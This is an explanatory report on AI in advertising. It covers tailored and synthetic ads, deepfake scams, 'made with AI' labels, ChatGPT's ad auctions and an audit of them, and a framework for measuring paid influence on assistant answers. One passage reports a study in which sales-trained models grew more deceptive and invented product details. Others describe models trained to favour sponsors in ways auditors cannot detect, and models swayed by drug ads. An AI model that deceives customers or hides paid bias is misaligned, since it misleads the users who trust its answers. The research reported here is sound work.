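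Researchers gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, one-line instructions such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", then asked for a contrasting advert for someone "reserved and quiet". In the first experiment, 120 people rated which advert in each pair was more effective and completed a personality questionnaire. For each standard deviation that people scored higher on extraversion, their ratings shifted 0.40 standard deviations towards the extravert's advert. The effect was 0.36 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness, with no clear effect for agreeableness. When 471 people repeated the task, the effects shrank to 0.29 for extraversion, 0.16 for openness and 0.20 for conscientiousness.

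Both experiments compared each advert with one written for the opposite personality. The results show that a well matched advert does better than a badly matched one, but not that tailoring beats a good advert written for everybody. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, report that tailoring political messages to people's demographics made them no more persuasive. They tested only one model and one way of instructing it, and say that other approaches might work.

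Results from newer studies are just as mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) let about 1,300 Americans divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities after reading an appeal from each. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the appeals and people wrote the rest. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were tailored to a very different reader, and some were general. In the first of two experiments, appeals tailored to the reader raised no more than general ones. In the second, they raised 13.7% of the bonus each, compared with 11.1% for general ones, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The AI's appeals raised slightly more than the human ones in both experiments, whether or not they were tailored.

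*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, by El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, tested tailored adverts for a travel article in live campaigns on Meta, Facebook's owner. Separate campaigns targeted British women, men, young adults and people over 55. None of the three styles of tailoring significantly raised engagement overall. Among the over-55s, 14% responded to an advert in a tone meant for older readers, compared with 19% for the general advert. This was not a true randomised trial, because Meta's software still chose which people in each group saw the advert.

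The same team found that tailored wording can change who sees an advert, even when the advertiser doesn't ask for a particular audience. With no text, 63% of the people Meta showed the advert to were men. Wording aimed at women cut this to 54%. Wording aimed at older people backfired, reducing their share of the audience from 14% to 8% in two of the three styles. Tailored text may therefore affect the delivery software more than it affects the reader.

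Using customers' purchase history produced a much larger gain. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, ran a randomised experiment on WhatsApp with an Indian shop that sells eco-friendly products. The shop sent some of its 21,328 customers a video in which an AI copy of its brand ambassador greeted them by name and suggested something to buy. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025), the share of people who clicked was 6.5 percentage points higher than for a general video and 9.4 points higher than for a personalised picture. Customers saw only one personalised video, so some of the effect may have been surprise at hearing their name.

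AI seems to have a clearer advantage when it writes adverts for a general audience than when it tailors them to individuals. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found that when AI tailored adverts to personality, they only matched those by human experts, winning 51.1% of comparisons. When the adverts instead used general techniques, such as an appeal to authority or to what other customers choose, the AI's versions won 59.1%. The experiment with general techniques also added pictures, so the change of technique may not explain the whole improvement. Still, on this evidence, tailored adverts have not yet borne out the fear that AI will find a secret weakness in each customer.

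### Training a model to sell

An advertiser can improve an AI's adverts by training the model on what sells, without knowing anything about individual customers. Meta has done this with AdLlama, a model that suggests new wordings for Facebook adverts. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta collected past adverts that differed only in their text and trained a reward model to predict which text got more clicks. Meta then trained AdLlama to write text that scored well. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers in early 2024, click-through rates were 6.7% higher than with a model that had only learned to imitate good adverts.

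The training formula penalised AdLlama for writing too much and for straying too far from the original model, but contained no separate penalty for false claims. Advertisers choose which suggestions to use and can edit them, so they can remove a false claim if they notice it and want to.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to sell also makes it less honest. They took two small open models, Qwen and Llama, and gave them descriptions of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. The training went like this:

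1. The model writes two sales pitches for the same product.
2. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, read both pitches, comment on them and pick one.
3. The researchers train the model on the pitch that most customers picked. In a second version of the method, called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the customers' comments.

The trained models then competed against their original versions on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked every pitch against the product description for misrepresentation. El and Zou found that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to be truthful.

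Those two figures come from different versions of the training. With the simpler method, Llama gained 6.3 percentage points over an even contest, and its deceptive pitches rose by 5.7%. With text feedback, it gained 5.9 points, and deceptive pitches rose by 14.0%, from 2.28% of all pitches to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of the runs the rate was the same before and after training. The evidence is stronger in a repeat of the experiment that described the simulated customers by age, income and similar facts. In that version, Llama's deceptive pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, with an increase in every run.

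Qwen's results fit the idea of a bargain less well, because in the main experiment it hardly sold more after training, even though the share of its pitches that were deceptive rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%.

One pitch shows how this kind of training can reward invented details. The original Llama or Qwen pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After training with text feedback, the pitch praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although silicone was not in the product description. The simulated customers read only the pitches, so they could reward an attractive detail but could not inspect or return the case. Real customers can, and El and Zou suggest that training on real people's feedback might reduce the problem. It would probably help most with claims that buyers can check for themselves.

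El and Zou showed real people pairs of pitches from Llama, and the participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The participants were choosing between descriptions, not spending money, but the result suggests that what a model learns from simulated customers can also work on people.

### Invented people and borrowed faces

A synthetic endorser is an AI-generated person who recommends a product. If the endorser only reads out the company's message, viewers may wrongly think that the company hired an actor, but that mistake hardly matters to whether they should buy the product. If the endorser says that a skin cream cured her rash, viewers come to believe that a real person had the rash and used the cream, which is false even if the cream works.

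A cloned celebrity creates a false belief about a particular person. The Indian shop's ambassador represented the brand and recorded 10 to 15 minutes of video for the copy, so customers were right to think that the ambassador endorsed the brand. At most, some thought that the ambassador had personally recorded a message for them. A deepfake, an AI imitation of a real person, is much worse when the person never agreed to it, because the endorsement is false.

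Generated reviews mislead people about how many independent customers liked a product. Suppose 20 buyers give a coat an average of three stars. If the seller adds 80 invented five-star reviews, the average rises to 4.6. Companies could already pay people to write fake reviews before language models, but a model can give each review a different voice and a plausible small complaint, which makes it harder to tell that the reviews have the same author.

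Scammers have used deepfakes to steal large sums. BNN Bloomberg reported that an 86-year-old woman had put over $900,000 into a fake cryptocurrency platform in a scam that used a deepfake of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister (Foran, 2026, *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam*). In November 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had blocked $4.7 million in attempted payments to a scam that used a deepfake of Elon Musk (Arntz, 2026, *Deepfake Elon Musk nearly costs viewers $4.7 million in crypto*).

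In 2025, people mentioned AI in 22,364 internet crime complaints to the FBI and reported losing almost $893 million in those cases, according to the bureau's annual report, as cited in *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026). Investment fraud accounted for more than $632 million of the losses. The figures leave out victims who never realised that AI was involved, but they include frauds that did not begin with an advert.

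### A real coat and an invented customer

An advert is not deceptive merely because AI made it. A clothes shop might photograph a real coat and use AI to put it on a woman who does not exist. Shoppers may wrongly think she is real, but they are deciding about the coat, and the picture may show its colour and cut accurately. The shop could also invent a customer who writes, "Two winters in and it still keeps the rain out." Shoppers would take this as evidence from somebody who had worn the coat in the rain. Because no such person exists, the review is deceptive even if the coat is waterproof.

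The picture can still mislead people about the coat. Software that generates the woman may also generate the way the fabric hangs on her, in which case shoppers learn nothing about how the coat fits. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, some shampoo adverts showed a bottle that AI had redesigned. Such an advert would also be misleading if the shop sold the shampoo in the old bottle. The problem does not depend on AI, since stylists have long pinned clothes at the back for photographs.

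Some shoppers do care whether the woman exists, perhaps because they want models and photographers to have work, or because they dislike comparing themselves with a body that nobody has. For them, hiding the use of AI conceals something relevant to their choice, much as hiding where the coat was made would. That is a good reason to tell them, but it doesn't make the picture as misleading as the review. (The law has separate rules for synthetic performers and fake reviews.)

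### What a "made with AI" label does

Telling people that AI made an advert can reduce the clicks it gets. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes how Lee and colleagues ran their adverts on Google's display network, which places banners on other companies' websites. Without a label, adverts made entirely by AI got 19% more clicks than adverts by human designers. Adverts with a label disclosing the use of AI got about 31.5% fewer clicks than the unlabelled human ones. People also rated identical pictures lower once they knew that AI had made them.

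Other studies of adverts also found that people dislike those that look artificial. Meguellati and colleagues report a penalty of 21.2 percentage points when participants correctly identified an advert as AI-made. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Columbia and Harvard analysed more than 16 billion views of online adverts. MediaPost gives average click-through rates of 0.76% for AI adverts and 0.65% for human ones, though the two did about equally well under strict statistical controls. AI adverts that people took for human-made did best. This doesn't prove that suspicion drove people away from the others, since adverts that look artificial may simply be worse.

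Labels have had much less effect on arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages about public policy were nearly as persuasive with an AI label as without one. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), labels made people think the content was less accurate but had little effect on the other outcomes. Matz and colleagues told some participants that AI had written the iPhone adverts and tailored them to personality types, and people still tended to prefer the advert that matched their own personality. Readers can judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it, but scrolling past a banner takes no thought, so a slight distaste may be enough to stop them clicking.

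The label also tells shoppers little about whether to trust an advert. The shop with the accurate coat picture would probably lose some customers by labelling it, although the picture misleads nobody about the coat. A "made with AI" label on the invented review could suggest that a real customer had used a chatbot to tidy up their wording. A notice that nobody had worn the coat would correct that false belief, but no seller would pay for a review that carried it. Scammers will not label their deepfakes, and *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* raises the possibility that people will trust unlabelled false content more because they assume a human made it.

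## The adverts now shown in AI assistants

The adverts in ChatGPT carry a different label, "sponsored", so users can tell that a company paid for them but not who or what wrote them. OpenAI began showing them to some American users in February 2026 and by October was selling them in 89 countries. Microsoft and Google also put adverts beside AI answers. Meta uses people's chats to choose adverts for its other apps, and Anthropic has promised to keep adverts out of its assistant, Claude.

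### Who sees ChatGPT's adverts and what selects them

ChatGPT shows adverts to logged-in adults on the free version or Go, a plan that costs $8 a month in the US. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people on more expensive plans don't see adverts, and neither do people who say they are under 18 or who OpenAI's software predicts are under 18. Free users can turn adverts off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

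An advert appears below the answer in a box with the company's name and logo, a headline, a short description, a picture and a link. A traveller who asks about quiet parts of Lisbon might get a few paragraphs on neighbourhoods, followed by an advert for a guesthouse.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI selects adverts for ChatGPT. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are strings of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find adverts that might fit. A language model interprets the chat and suggests candidates, and an auction decides between them. The advertising software runs separately from the system that writes the answer, so a fault in it doesn't delay the reply.

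OpenAI selects adverts using the current conversation, the advert's text and the page it links to. Advertisers can add "context hints", which describe the conversations where their product might be relevant. If the user has left personalisation on, OpenAI also uses past chats, stored memories and earlier reactions to adverts. A traveller who confided a fear of flying last month might therefore see a different advert today, unless OpenAI's safeguards for sensitive subjects filter it out.

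OpenAI gives advertisers totals for views, clicks, spending and conversions (purchases or other actions that follow a click), according to *Ads in ChatGPT*, its help page for advertisers. Advertisers don't get the chats, the memories or any personal details. They can give OpenAI more detailed information by putting a pixel, a small piece of tracking code, on their own websites or by sending it their sales records. OpenAI uses this information to improve its choice of adverts.

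A click can still suggest to the advertiser what the user was discussing. Advertisers write context hints for each group of adverts and may add tracking codes to their links. A lender could write one group of adverts for conversations about debt and give those adverts their own link. Anyone who arrived through that link would probably have been discussing debt, although the hints don't guarantee a match.

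### A worked auction

OpenAI calls its method a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a plain second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only about as much as the second-highest bid. Weighting by relevance usually means multiplying each bid by a score for how well the advert suits the conversation. Suppose three companies want to appear below the answer about quiet parts of Lisbon:

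| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party hostel | $5.00 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Booking site | $4.00 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Quiet guesthouse | $3.00 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The guesthouse wins with the lowest bid and pays about $2.67 per click (2.4 ÷ 0.9), the smallest amount that would still have matched the booking site. The hostel would have had to bid more than $9 to win. Because the winner's own bid doesn't set the price, each company does best by bidding what a click is worth to it.

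These numbers are invented, though OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI has not published its exact formula, and the biggest unknown is what counts as relevance. It says it selects adverts for "expected relevance and outcomes" and aims to serve both advertisers and users. If the score mostly predicts clicks, an advert that alarms the traveller about noisy hotels could beat one that calmly describes a good hotel. Even a perfect score would only find the best match among the companies that bid, so the traveller can't rely on the box to find the best hotel in Lisbon.

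### From a US test to 89 countries

The US test began on 9 February. Canada, Australia and New Zealand followed in the spring, and by 11 August OpenAI had added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported revenue running at $1 billion a year at the end of August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

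Advertisers at first paid per thousand views, so OpenAI earned the same whether or not anyone responded. In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced payment per click and a website where any business could buy adverts directly. By the end of August, most campaigns paid for clicks or used OpenAI's software to look for people likely to buy or sign up. OpenAI now has a direct reason to learn which users will act on an advert. It also offers "custom audiences", which in online advertising usually means groups that the advertiser defines, such as past customers. Whether this conflicts with OpenAI's February promise of guardrails against narrow targeting depends on how small an audience an advertiser may choose.

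New advert formats arrived over the summer. OpenAI tested boxes that show several advertisers in July, and Digiday reported in August on product carousels, which OpenAI can fill directly from a retailer's product list. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks an advert can chat with an AI agent that the advertiser sponsors. For example, they could ask the guesthouse's agent about street noise or late check-in.

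A Sponsored Agent is much like the clerk at Blue's airport desk, but the traveller comes to it from a conversation with an assistant that seemed to be on their side, and may keep trusting what they read. In April, The Next Web (2026) raised a similar worry about a conversational advert that the advertising company Smartly was helping to build, because the advert mimicked the chat people had come to ChatGPT for.

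In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced picture adverts that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image, with the first test in the United States. OpenAI says it labels these adverts and keeps them separate from the user's picture. In May, StackAdapt's *Everything you need to know about advertising on ChatGPT right now*, a guide from one of OpenAI's advertising partners, had still listed image generation among the places where adverts did not appear.

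MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI's software may change an advertiser's headlines, resize pictures, adjust links and translate text to make an advert more relevant. In November, OpenAI let companies buy adverts through Magnite and PubMatic, two firms that connect advertisers with publishers. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* attributes the deals to a surplus of empty advertising slots. OpenAI still decides which adverts appear and where.

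OpenAI has loosened its advertising rules on sensitive subjects. In February, it ruled out adverts near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". By August it was accepting some health and finance adverts, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules since March. OpenAI can accept a health company's adverts without showing them to someone who is discussing an illness, and it says its safeguards still keep adverts out of sensitive conversations.

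The distinction may be hard to maintain. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that one of the success stories OpenAI told advertisers in October was that WeightWatchers found customers more cheaply through ChatGPT than through search adverts. A request for dinner recipes can turn into a conversation about someone's weight within two messages, and the safeguard works only if software detects the change.

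### An audit with 91 simulated accounts

Most of what is known about ChatGPT's adverts comes from OpenAI. The main independent evidence is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published in August 2026. They ran a "sock puppet" audit, in which researchers create accounts that behave like particular kinds of people and record what each account sees. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they built 91 accounts to represent different income and racial groups and used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations. They collected 3,602 adverts from 191 advertisers, or about one for every 35 conversations.

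Retailers and companies in the information sector placed about 57% of the adverts. Most adverts promoted a company rather than a particular product, and all the adverts were "clearly separated" from ChatGPT's answers. That supports OpenAI's account of the layout, but it doesn't show that advertising didn't affect the answers. To test that, the researchers would have needed to compare them with answers from a ChatGPT that sold no adverts. The audit also came before Sponsored Agents and the picture adverts.

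Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get adverts, whatever their race. For every extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an advert fell by 2%. Over a difference of $50,000, this compounds to a factor of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so the poorer account's odds would be almost three times as high. Race had no significant effect, but the study had too few accounts to rule one out.

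The audit did not establish why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted certain groups, or the accounts may have had different conversations. Nothing in the audit shows that OpenAI meant to target poorer users. The gap could be wider among real users, since wealthier people can pay for a plan without adverts. An extra advert for trainers does little harm, but the same pattern would be more worrying for high-interest loans, so the audit is worth repeating now that OpenAI accepts some finance adverts.

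### How other companies use adverts and chats

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* compared the companies' official policies as of May 2026. They differ both in where adverts appear and in what happens to the conversation:

| Product | Where paid adverts appear | What selects them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer | The current chat and, with personalisation on, past chats |
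| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | The whole conversation in that session |
| Google AI Overviews | Above or below the AI summary and, in some countries, within it | Google's existing advertising auctions |
| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed in the chat | Chats may help select adverts on Meta's other platforms |
| Claude | Nowhere | Not applicable |

Copilot introduces each advert with what Microsoft calls an "ad voice", a short explanation of how the advert relates to the conversation. This helps users understand why they are seeing it. It also gives the advertiser a sentence linking the product to the user's problem, which ChatGPT's box does not provide.

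Google places adverts closest to the answer. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that Google brought adverts to AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and extended them to eleven more countries by December. Businesses don't bid separately for these places, because their ordinary search and shopping campaigns are already eligible. Figures for the 2026 holiday season also cover AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports that clothes and electronics attract most of the adverts. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) noted that Google said in January it had no current plans for adverts in Gemini, its separate assistant, but by spring Search Engine Land (2026) was reporting that Google had not ruled them out.

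Meta AI's answers contain no disclosed adverts, but Meta uses the conversations to choose adverts it shows elsewhere. Someone who talks to Meta AI about a hiking trip may later see an advert for boots on Instagram. The advert will be labelled, but the user may not connect it with the chat. People may prefer this to ChatGPT's advert box if they mostly worry about biased advice, but may find it worse if they mostly worry about privacy.

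Anthropic has pledged that Claude users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and that those answers will not include unrequested placements of other companies' products. The last commitment does not cover Anthropic's own products, so Claude could still have the kind of brand bias that Kran and colleagues tested for.

### The case for adverts

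Running an assistant for more than a billion people is expensive, and hundreds of millions of them pay nothing. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI executive Fidji Simo argues that adverts let people who can't or won't pay use better tools with fewer limits. A student who can't afford $8 a month may gain far more from a capable assistant than they lose by scrolling past an advert. Without adverts, that student would probably get a weaker free version or a tighter limit on messages.

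OpenAI also needs the money more than its largest rivals do. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* points out that, unlike them, it has no older business to cover its costs. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, opposes the plan and cites internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026.

Adverts need not corrupt the answers. OpenAI runs the advert and answer systems separately, says that it does not try to increase the time people spend in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust ahead of revenue in its published principles. It has some commercial reason to mean this, because people who come to ChatGPT for advice could switch to an assistant without adverts if they came to think advertisers were paying to influence that advice.

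### Whether the separation will last

Critics answer that who pays matters more than good intentions. In *Advertising Will Change AI*, the Canadian internet policy clinic CIPPIC argues that adverts bring in a second customer with "the real money", and that the developer will gradually move from improving the tool for its users to shaping the users for its advertisers. Brin and Page long ago made the same prediction about search engines, which people trust less than AI assistants.

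OpenAI's advertising target gives the argument some support. AdExchanger reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect $100 billion from advertising within four years, about a hundred times August's rate of roughly $1 billion a year. With 1.2 billion weekly users, August's rate comes to less than a dollar per user a year, while the target would require about $83 from the same number of users. Adding users and countries will supply part of the increase, but OpenAI will probably also have to show more adverts, charge more for them or make them more effective at selling.

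OpenAI staff expect the adverts to look more like the rest of ChatGPT. In the interview *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, Asad Awan of OpenAI said the company wanted to make them "very native". MarTech's *OpenAI and Google reveal competing visions for AI ads* describes his model of labelled, sponsored replies that would appear within the response and match the assistant's tone. "Native" can simply mean well suited to what the user is doing, and Awan insisted on clear labels. Still, The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* predicts that adverts will spread beyond the box, since advertisers benefit most from an advert that nobody recognises as one.

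So far, the changes since February support the critics only in part. OpenAI has widened the range of products, the places where adverts appear and the ways to target them, all within nine months. It has not withdrawn the label or the promise that adverts don't influence answers. (Adverts woven into the answer itself would break that promise, and no large company has announced that it sells them.)

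Users cannot check the promise. A free user could compare an answer with a friend's on a paid plan, but the two plans may use different models. Adverts could also influence answers even if separate systems handled the two. Suppose OpenAI tests two new versions of ChatGPT, and users of one click on more adverts because it steers conversations towards shopping. OpenAI could choose that version without ever showing the model an advert. There is no evidence that it has done so, but an outsider could not tell. Independent auditors could find out if they could see how the company chooses between versions and which measures it rewards.

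### Whether an ad-free pledge will last

Companies have changed their minds about adverts before. MediaPost recalled in February that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once described them as a last resort. OpenAI now promises always to offer a way to avoid adverts, including a paid plan without them. The promise doesn't guarantee that any particular plan will stay ad-free, and people who pay for the Go plan already see adverts.

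Anthropic has more to lose by breaking its pledge, because it ran Super Bowl adverts that implicitly contrasted Claude with ChatGPT. Going back on such a public promise would embarrass the company and drive away some customers. But a company can keep its assistant ad-free only while paying customers or investors cover the cost of serving everyone else, and Anthropic could face the same choice as OpenAI if that money ran short.

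Users would notice if sponsored links appeared beside Claude's answers, but Anthropic's promise that advertisers won't influence the answers is as hard for them to check as OpenAI's.

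## How payment can change the answer itself

Companies that sell adverts beside an assistant's answers promise that the money doesn't affect the answers. To check this, an auditor would have to compare the answers with those the assistant would have given if nobody had paid. Jingyi Qiu and Qiaozhu Mei of the University of Michigan turn this comparison into a formula in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*.

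### A formula for commercial influence

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

For the traveller looking for a hotel in Lisbon, the symbols have these meanings:

- x is the product that somebody wants to promote, here one particular hotel.
- u stands for the user's preferences, such as a quiet room for under €150.
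- c is the context, which includes the question and the conversation so far.
- π is the commercial intervention, for example a line in the system prompt that favours the hotel.
- ∅ means no intervention.
- P(x | …) is the probability that the assistant recommends the hotel under the conditions after the bar.

The word "do" comes from causal statistics and means deliberately making the change while leaving everything else alone. Simply comparing hotels that pay with hotels that don't could mislead an auditor, because the paying hotels may also be the famous ones, which an assistant would name more often anyway.

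Suppose an auditor asks the same question 100 times without the payment, and 10 of the answers name the hotel. With the payment, 35 out of 100 name it. The payment's influence is 25 percentage points. The auditor can't detect this influence from a single answer, because about 10 of the 35 would probably have named the hotel anyway, and they may read exactly like the other 25.

Answers vary by chance, so with 100 of each kind the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 14 and 36 points. Smaller effects require many more answers to detect. The auditor would need nearly 4,000 of each kind to reliably distinguish a hotel that appears in 10% of answers from one that appears in 12%. The slight adjustments that Brin and Page worried about would therefore be hard to detect, even though they would be easy to make. An outside auditor also has no access to the unpaid version.

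Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai avoided that problem by adding the adverts themselves. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes how they gave 12 models 33 medical cases written by physicians, each either alone or straight after a real, clearly labelled drug advert. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advert and 47.6% with it.

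An average can be a poor guide to any one question. In four of the cases, models went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it. If all 12 models did so, those four cases would account for almost the entire average (4 ÷ 33 is about 12%), and the adverts would have made little overall difference to the other 29.

The models often switched between drugs that were all suitable, and the adverts did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. A doctor who checked the answers one at a time might have found nothing wrong. The study doesn't show that the adverts in ChatGPT have this effect, because the researchers put the adverts into the text the models read, whereas OpenAI says it keeps its advertising system separate.

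The formula measures how much an answer changes, not how much harm the change does. For example, a payment could lead the assistant to mention an excellent hotel it would otherwise have missed. The unpaid answers may also be biased, and the formula would count any bias from the training text as zero influence.

### Four tiers of influence

Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers, according to what the intervention changes.

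The most visible tier is the product mention, where the assistant names a hotel because somebody paid for the mention. An auditor can search the answers for the name, and software can already detect many adverts that a model has written into a reply. The remaining difficulty is finding out which hotel the assistant would have named without the payment.

The next tier is framing, which makes a whole category or way of seeing the question more prominent. In one of Qiu and Mei's examples, supplement makers sponsor answers about tiredness, so the assistant talks about vitamin deficiencies instead of sleep and exercise. A brand can benefit from framing even if nobody pays for it to be named. Suppose 40% of unpaid answers about Lisbon recommend small hotels and the rest recommend apartments. If a quarter of the small-hotel answers name a particular hotel, it appears in 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% of all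 answers. If an association of small hotels then pays to raise the 40% to 70%, the hotel appears in 0.70 × 0.25 = 17.5% of answers.

An auditor can detect framing only by comparing many answers with an unpaid baseline. Searching for particular words won't work, because the favoured category may be a good suggestion and the evidence may lie in what the answer leaves out. Even with the baseline, paid framing is hard to distinguish from a slant the model acquired in training.

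In the third tier, redirection, the payment changes what the user or the agent does next. An accurate and balanced account of Lisbon's hotels could end with a link to one booking site. Perplexity's sponsored follow-up questions, which the company has reportedly phased out, are among the few public examples. Agents make redirection more powerful, because an agent may choose between Expedia and Booking.com before the user sees anything. A service the agent never calls doesn't appear at all, whereas a search engine still lists the rivals it demotes. To detect redirection, an auditor has to estimate what the user would have done without the suggestion. Even a suggestion to "check the reviews first" could be sensible advice or paid promotion for a review site.

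In the last tier, the assistant shapes users' preferences over time. An assistant that praised the same chain for a year might teach a traveller to value whatever that chain does well. An agent could also store a favourable note about the chain in its memory and carry it into every later conversation. Any one conversation may be unobjectionable, so researchers would have to follow users for months and separate the assistant's effect from other influences. There is little direct evidence that any company does this. Qiu and Mei rely mainly on related experiments, such as those in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions on social issues.

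The order of the tiers is only a rough guide to how hard each is to detect. Qiu and Mei point out that a branded object in an AI-generated picture may be harder to detect than one-sided framing in text. A single answer can also combine several tiers, and an auditor who finds the brand name may miss the rest.

The later tiers are also harder to sell. An advertiser can pay per click for a mention, but a slightly more favourable framing has no obvious unit to charge for. This may protect users for a while. It may not protect them for long, because television advertisers have paid for gradual changes in attitude for decades and measured them with surveys.

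### How the money can get in

The simplest method is for an operator to tell the model, in its system prompt, to favour a sponsor. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to such instructions. An auditor who could read the prompt would see the instruction.

Payment can also affect which documents the model reads. Retrieval software scores pages by how relevant they are to the question, and a company could add a bonus for pages whose owners pay. If a newspaper's travel guide scores 0.80 and a sponsor's page 0.75, a bonus of 0.10 puts the sponsor's page first. The model may then summarise the pages it receives faithfully and still give a slanted answer. The system prompt would not mention the payment, so an auditor would need the retrieval scores.

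A company could also add the advert after the model has finished the answer. The mildest version inserts a paid sentence and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study where people prefer an advert to appear.

Other systems rewrite more of the answer. *PILA* (2026) describes a reply to a question about "liver qi stagnation", a diagnosis in traditional Chinese medicine, that had to include a product called LIVERITE. A simpler method jumped from the explanation to the sales pitch. PILA kept the explanation but added a passage about liver function that led smoothly into the advert. Its three automated quality scores rose from 3.2–3.5 to 4.2–4.3. One of those scores is higher when the advert does not feel pasted in, so a system tuned to raise it will tend to make the transition from answer to advert harder to notice.

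Training can make a model better at this. For *NaiAD*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) assembled 58,999 answers with adverts built into them, all but 623 written by language models. They found four common ways of linking a question to a product. One is to identify the emotion behind the question and present the product as relief, much as the airline in the earlier example used the traveller's fear of flying. Zhang and colleagues argue that such adverts can be helpful and clearly labelled, and models trained on their best examples scored higher for both users and advertisers. Labelling matters a great deal here because the training rewards adverts that fit smoothly into the answer.

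*LLM-Auction* (2025) goes further and trains a small model to give higher bidders more prominent and favourable places in its answers. The model's prompts still contain the bids, so an auditor with access could find them. A model trained to favour one permanent sponsor would need no bid or instruction in its prompts, so an auditor could not detect the favouritism by reading them.

### Auctions inside the text

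A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, proposed letting advertisers bid to change those probabilities. Each advertiser has its own model, or its own prompt for a shared model. The system averages their probabilities and gives more weight to higher bids. With two advertisers, the formula is:

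q(t) = (b₁ × p₁(t) + b₂ × p₂(t)) ÷ (b₁ + b₂)

Here t is a possible next word, p₁(t) and p₂(t) are the probabilities the two advertisers' models give it, b₁ and b₂ are the bids, and q(t) is the probability the system uses.

Suppose the airline Blue bids $3 and a guesthouse bids $1 to influence a joint advert that begins "Enjoy Lisbon with a relaxing". Blue's model gets three-quarters of the weight:

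| Next word | Blue's model | Guesthouse's model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| flight | 70% | 10% | 55% |
| stay | 10% | 70% | 25% |
| holiday | 20% | 20% | 20% |

For "flight", the sum is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 10% = 55%. If the guesthouse raised its bid to $3, "flight" and "stay" would each have a 40% chance. The system draws a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Since each word affects the ones after it, the choice between "flight" and "stay" may decide what the rest of the advert is about.

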